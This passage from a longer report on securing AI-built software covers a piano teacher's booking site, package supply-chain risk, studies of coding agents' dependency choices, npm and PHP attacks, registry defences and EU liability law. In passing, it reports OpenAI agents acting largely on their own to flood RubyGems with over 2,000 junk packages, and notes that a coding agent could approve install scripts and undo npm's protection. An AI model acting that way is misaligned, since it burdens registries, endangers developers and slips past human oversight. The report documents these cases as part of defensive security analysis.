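The first level also requires a security contact for reporting flaws, and the second requires a private way to report them. For the booking site, an e-mail address at the bottom of the page is enough if the teacher reads the mail sent to it. Digg's *Using open source*, a checklist from Sweden's agency for digital government, tells people to report vulnerabilities privately, which gives the owner time to fix them.

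The teacher should set aside a regular time, such as an hour each month, to install new versions, run the access tests and look at the backups. Urgent security fixes should be installed as soon as they arrive. The teacher will not find new flaws in the site's own code this way.

OpenSSF requires a notice about the end of security updates only at its third level, for projects with many regular users, but a small project can write one in a few minutes. Digg advises against using abandoned software, and users can follow that advice only if they know the maintainer has stopped. For a package, the notice should give the date of the last security fix and, if possible, suggest an alternative. For the booking site, a notice alone does not protect anyone, so the teacher should tell parents the closing date, give them any records they need, take the site offline, cancel its keys, and delete the data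 and the backups.

### When to get outside help

OpenSSF doesn't require another person to approve every change until its third level. That threshold may suit open-source packages, but it comes too late for the booking site, where a leak could harm families even if only thirty had signed up. The kind of data matters more than the number of users. If a site holds other people's private details and its owner can't read the access rules, an experienced programmer should review those rules before the first real family signs up. The site needs another review when the teacher adds a new kind of account, changes the login or starts taking payments.

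Professional developers also find that such prototypes need work. When a team at the software consultancy Thoughtworks had to scale up an application that a non-technical colleague had vibe-coded, "serious cracks" prevented its safe release, according to *The VibeSec Reckoning* by Drew-Lopez and Edeokoh. Waseem and colleagues ran a scanner on seven early prototypes, and it reported 970 security issues. Many of these raw findings may have been false alarms or duplicates, but somebody would still have had to sort them.

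OpenSSF estimated in 2023 that a full outside audit costs at least $50,000, which is far too much for a piano teacher. It would be more realistic to have a programmer spend a few hours reviewing only the access rules, the keys and the tests. AI review is useful preparation for the programmer's review but doesn't replace it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that organisations using AI to find flaws still need human expertise, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

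Much of the free help in 2026 consists of training and instructions:

- The Linux Foundation has a free course on secure software development with AI, which OpenSSF (2026) recommends for developers and decision-makers.
- OpenSSF's model instructions can go straight into an assistant's settings. The teacher should copy only the relevant parts, because OpenSSF warns that irrelevant ones can lead to unnecessary or even incorrect code.
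- Red Hat's *AI code paradox* describes a free library of more than 130 sets of security instructions that agents can use while writing and testing code.
- Australian and New Zealand agencies have published a guide and checklist for small businesses that use AI tools, NCSC New Zealand reports. It is probably the easiest starting point for a non-programmer, but it is about using AI safely in general.
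- Open-source projects can join events such as Security Slam 2026, which helped dozens of them meet OpenSSF's baseline, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*.

None of these gives the teacher someone to read a private site's code. A parent who works in software or a former colleague may be willing to read it, though they can miss problems too.

Until then, the site should stay a prototype. Deng and colleagues advise against casually exposing vibe-coded applications to real users, because no prompt or tool they tested eliminated all the flaws. In March 2026, the NCSC's technical leadership called the risk of AI-generated code intolerable for many organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

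The booking site should stay private if one test family can see the other's data, if a leaked key still works, if the teacher has never restored a backup, or if nobody able to understand the access rules has read them. Leaving the web address unadvertised doesn't make the site private, because scanners and search engines can find it. In the meantime, the teacher can keep the prototype on one computer, show parents a version filled with invented families, and continue to arrange real lessons by e-mail.

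## Effects on the software supply chain

The software supply chain is all the code, people, accounts and services through which software reaches its users. A leak from the piano teacher's booking site would mainly harm the families who use it. A flaw in a package can do much more damage because other people build the package into their own software.

### How one package reaches strangers

Suppose the teacher publishes one part of the booking site, a few dozen lines that fit lessons around school holidays, as an npm package. The maintainer of a popular calendar package adds it to save an afternoon's work. A company then uses the calendar package to build an appointment system, which a hospital buys. When the company's developers installed the calendar package, npm automatically installed the teacher's package too, and nobody at the company or the hospital has heard of the teacher.

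Some real packages have spread this way. Nesbitt's *weekend at bernies* (2026) lists several tiny npm packages that have had no maintainer activity in years, though three to five million projects depend on each.

Open Source Security (2025) found that about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects had a single maintainer. The number of maintainers was unknown for another 4 million, so the share among projects with data was about 90%. Among the 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads a month, about half had one maintainer. About 900,000 people maintained npm's more than 4 million single-maintainer packages, so one stolen account can often affect several packages.

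*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) estimated how much a change in the maintenance of each PyPI package would affect the packages that depend on it. Of 718,750 packages, 730 accounted for about 80% of the total effect, and 43% of those 730 had a single maintainer. The model simulates changes in recent project activity, not security failures.

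These data describe how software depends on individuals, not the quality of AI-built code. Many of the packages are older than code assistants, and some of their maintainers work with others.

### When failures are not independent

A web application can have hundreds of dependencies. Suppose one has 500, each with a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, and that the compromises are independent. The chance of at least one is

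1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39

or about 39%. The 0.1% is only an illustration and is too high for an average package. Even the worst attack described below hit at most about 0.03% of npm's packages, though attackers prefer popular ones.

It is also unrealistic to assume that packages are compromised independently. Suppose 50 people maintain the 500 packages, ten each, and an attacker who takes over one person's account can change all ten. If each account has a 0.1% chance of compromise a year, the chance of at least one compromise falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The average stays at half a compromised package a year, but each compromise now affects ten packages at once. This is worse for the wider supply chain than the lower probability suggests, because thousands of products may need repairs on the same day.

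Shared tools connect packages in the same way. Packages with unrelated maintainers may use the same registry, code host and publishing system, so a fault in any of these can expose them all. Code assistants add another connection, because one model can recommend the same unsafe package or write the same faulty permission check for thousands of people. Using different models helps only partly, since Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented.

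### How agents choose packages and versions

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether coding agents choose current package versions. They wrote 60 requests that called for a package without naming one, such as one to set up a project for heavy calculations with arrays. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each handled every request three times. In runs that used the expected package, Opus declared an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%.

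| Where the package came from | Outdated, Opus 5.5 | Outdated, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI | 0% | 0% |

For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly ran commands that fetch the newest release, although the npm result comes from fewer than ten runs per agent. GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for testing and publishing projects, have no such command. The agents wrote those version numbers from memory, and specified version 4 of one common action when version 7 was available.

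An outdated version of a package is not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose one because the newest release would not run on the machine. But if a model has learned to recommend an old version with a known flaw, it will recommend that version to many developers.

Sharma and colleagues' program, YUL, checks each declared version against the registry and blocks outdated ones before the agent can save them. In runs with outdated versions, agents using YUL ended on the latest release 93% of the time with Opus and 96% of the time with DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes flagged the correction as a possible attack because it did not recognize the newer version.

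However, always requiring the newest release conflicts with the advice to wait a few days before installing one. If an attacker had just published a malicious update, YUL would direct agents to it. A rule like Dependabot's, which delays updates by three days except for security fixes, would probably be safer.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined packages that AI agents and people had added or updated in public pull requests. Agents chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Switching to a safe version required a major version upgrade, which can break an application, for 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 13% of people's.

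Overall, the agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Singla and colleagues did not know whether agents and people had similar tasks. People may have opened more pull requests to fix vulnerable packages, which would explain much of the difference in fixes.

Agents rarely seem to add packages to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency, and that 75% of those specified a version. An agent that starts with an empty project, however, has to choose every package.

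People also appear to be making fewer of these choices themselves. *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (Staltz, 2026) reports that Google searches for "date picker", a common part of web pages, fell by about 80% in two years, while downloads of one popular date-picker package kept growing. Staltz, who works for the security company Socket, concludes that AI now largely controls the supply chain. The search data are too narrow to establish that, but they are consistent with a few models making decisions that many programmers used to make separately.

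### Whether AI has increased the number of packages

The increase in new packages came later than many people expected. In March 2026, *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) reported no obvious rise in new PyPI packages since the release of ChatGPT. Gallagher and Dimmendaal added an update in April because people had created more than 25,000 packages in March, nearly double the number a year earlier. PyPI (2025) had reported just over 130,000 new projects for 2025, or about 11,000 a month.

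Other registries show similar growth. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) compared average yearly growth in new packages in the two years or so before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, with growth afterwards. It rose from 1% to 23% on PyPI and from 19% to 123% on Rust's registry, crates.io. Staltz found that the number of new packages on npm rose from about 40,000 in January 2026 to 100,000 in May.

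AI is the most likely main cause of the acceleration, but none of these figures proves it. Malo and colleagues note that spam, registry policies and changes in who writes software may also matter. The best-fitting start date for the acceleration also differed between registries. Staltz found that the share of new npm packages with an em dash in their introductory text rose from about 5% to 30%. Models often use em dashes, so this suggests that AI wrote more of the descriptions, though not necessarily more of the code.

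Some of the new packages are useless. In May 2026, more than 2,000 junk packages appeared on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and the registry had to freeze new sign-ups for four days. Researchers traced the packages to a group of OpenAI agents working largely on their own, according to The News International's *OpenAI agents flood RubyGems with 2,000 junk packages* (2026). A package that nobody installs does little direct harm, but large numbers of them make it harder for registries to find dangerous ones.

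### Stolen accounts and faulty code

In most of the major registry attacks of 2025 and 2026, including the npm attack of September 2025, criminals used stolen accounts to publish malicious versions of trusted packages. Later in 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm used credentials stolen from maintainers to publish altered versions of their packages, according to Upwind's *Shai Hulud 2.0*. The worm could then steal credentials from anyone who installed these versions and use them to spread to more packages.

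Large companies were also vulnerable. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, which together had about 80,000 weekly downloads.

The ChainDrop worm followed in August. Muncaster (2026) reports over 400 affected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar reports over 1,300 in *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. According to TechRadar, this attack also started with compromised GitHub accounts belonging to people behind popular packages.

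These attacks did not depend on a flaw in the packages' own code, so better AI-written code would not have prevented them. But a code assistant can still contribute indirectly, for example by putting a maintainer's publishing key in public code, where an attacker can find it and use it to release a malicious version.

Other incidents involved faulty code in the registries' own systems. npm's Trusted Publishing lets an approved automated process publish a package, so the maintainer need not store a long-lasting key that someone could steal. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in this defence. On 23 November 2026, an attacker exploited a software flaw to run commands on the servers of Hex.pm, the registry for the Elixir and Erlang languages. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, the Hex.pm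 team found all packages unchanged, but the attacker may have read e-mail addresses and scrambled passwords. Nesbitt does not attribute the flaw to AI.

Databricks, a data company, studied roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 to October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up only 7% of them but over 99% of the recorded downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. The 7% is about 380 packages, fewer than ChainDrop alone reportedly hit, so the study must have missed some or counted them differently. Download counts also include automated downloads. Even so, the difference is so large that hijacked packages almost certainly reach far more people than packages created to be malicious, including any slopsquatting packages. For a solo developer whose package has become popular, protecting the publishing account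 may matter as much as fixing the code.

### The PHP emergency

AI can also make old, handwritten code more dangerous by helping people find and exploit its flaws. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working attacks and reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

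After PHP was repaired, operators still had to install the fix. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes emergency patching around the world. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed version and how to confirm that it was installed. These are typical supply-chain problems, because a company may rely on PHP through a product it bought.

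*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports exploitation attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity soon after their release. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. Whittaker nevertheless concludes that a wave of mass website hacks was largely averted. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious flaw, which would not get an emergency patch.

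PHP has a foundation behind it and had advance warning. A package with one unpaid maintainer may have neither. For *weekend at bernies*, Nesbitt examined 5,874 projects behind the most heavily used packages on 16 package managers:

| Status | Share of projects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 48.8% | Regular changes or a release in the past year |
| Dormant | 20.2% | Little development, but someone still responds |
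| Dead | 12.1% | Formally closed, or nobody responded to requests |
| Unknown | 18.9% | No activity and no requests to respond to |

Nesbitt applied the label "dead" fairly cautiously and didn't count a project as dead just because its code had stopped changing. A small package may be finished. But it still needs someone to respond if a person using AI finds a flaw in it, and Nesbitt found 110 published advisories with no fixed version available.

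Sometimes a volunteer writes a fix that doesn't reach users. Among the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had only one account that could publish a new version. If the account's owner has lost the login or stopped reading messages, the fix can sit in the project's public repository while npm or PyPI keeps delivering the vulnerable version. Linux distributions have staff and volunteers who can add a missing fix, but package registries have no equivalent.

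An abandoned package can also prevent applications that use it from installing a security fix for another package. This can happen when the abandoned package accepts only versions 1.x of the other package and the fix comes out in version 2.0.

### Changes at the registries

Settings that delay the adoption of new releases spread to many more package tools in 2026. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists Yarn, Deno, Bundler and several others. A delay could also hold back urgent fixes, such as those for PHP, so Renovate and Hex, like Dependabot, can now lift it when someone publishes an advisory about the older version. Fixes still have to wait for the advisory, and GitHub was taking weeks to review advisories.

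npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, also no longer runs packages' install scripts unless the developer approves them (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). Previously, a malicious package could run code on a computer as soon as someone installed it. The new default removes that opportunity, but malicious code elsewhere in the package can still run when the developer starts the application. A coding agent with permission to approve scripts could also undo the protection.

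PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. Without this rule, an attacker with a stolen account could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and a tool that checks only the release's age might accept the file. npm has begun scanning packages for malware when people publish them, and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, has cut the maximum life of its publishing keys from 365 days to 30.

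Most of these defences protect people who don't know about them, so they are especially valuable for someone like the piano teacher. But the teacher's tools have to be up to date. Nesbitt mentions an old version of the package manager pnpm that ignored the delay setting without warning, so its user would have seemed protected but wasn't.

Registries have to pay for this work while demand grows. They will serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, and most of their donations and grants come from a few donors. Maintainers also have a funding problem. Only about a third of the 730 most influential packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues identified had a donation link, though nearly all had contact details.

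### The Cyber Resilience Act and product liability

Two European Union laws affect who must prevent software flaws and who pays for the harm those flaws cause. Neither law exempts AI-written code.

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for software and connected devices that businesses supply in the EU. The text adopted in 2024 requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents starting on 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

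The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

| Who | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
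|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who gives away an open-source package without commercial activity | Not covered | Not covered |
| Solo developer who sells software | Has a manufacturer's duties | Liable for damage from defects |
| Company that puts the hobbyist's package in its product | Must check the package and deal with flaws in it | Liable for damage the package causes in its product |

A hobbyist's obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act depend mainly on whether the activity is commercial. Selling the software counts as commercial activity, and charging for support or using the package to promote a paid service may count too. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not. Organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use, such as foundations, can be classed separately as "stewards", which have lighter duties and face no fines.

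A solo seller has to assess the product's risks, supply it with secure settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years, even if the application took only a weekend to build. Most ordinary products don't need an outside assessor, and the smallest firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

The Act covers downloadable applications but generally not standalone websites. It would therefore probably not cover the piano teacher's booking site, but it would cover a phone booking app that the teacher sold to other teachers. The Product Liability Directive could apply to both versions if the teacher supplied them commercially.

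Even then, a leak of the families' invoices would not normally lead to compensation under the Directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not the exposure of data in itself. The EU's data protection law covers such leaks, whether the business is small or large.

A company cannot avoid responsibility for its product because a hobbyist wrote the faulty part. If the company bought the part from a solo seller, an injured person can claim from either. A small software supplier can ask the company to waive, in their contract, its right to recover the compensation from the supplier.

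This division is sensible because the company earns money from the product and is better able to test it. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, a company that finds a flaw in a package it uses will also have to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. That could save unpaid maintainers considerable work, but the fix won't reach other users if the only person who can publish it has left the project.
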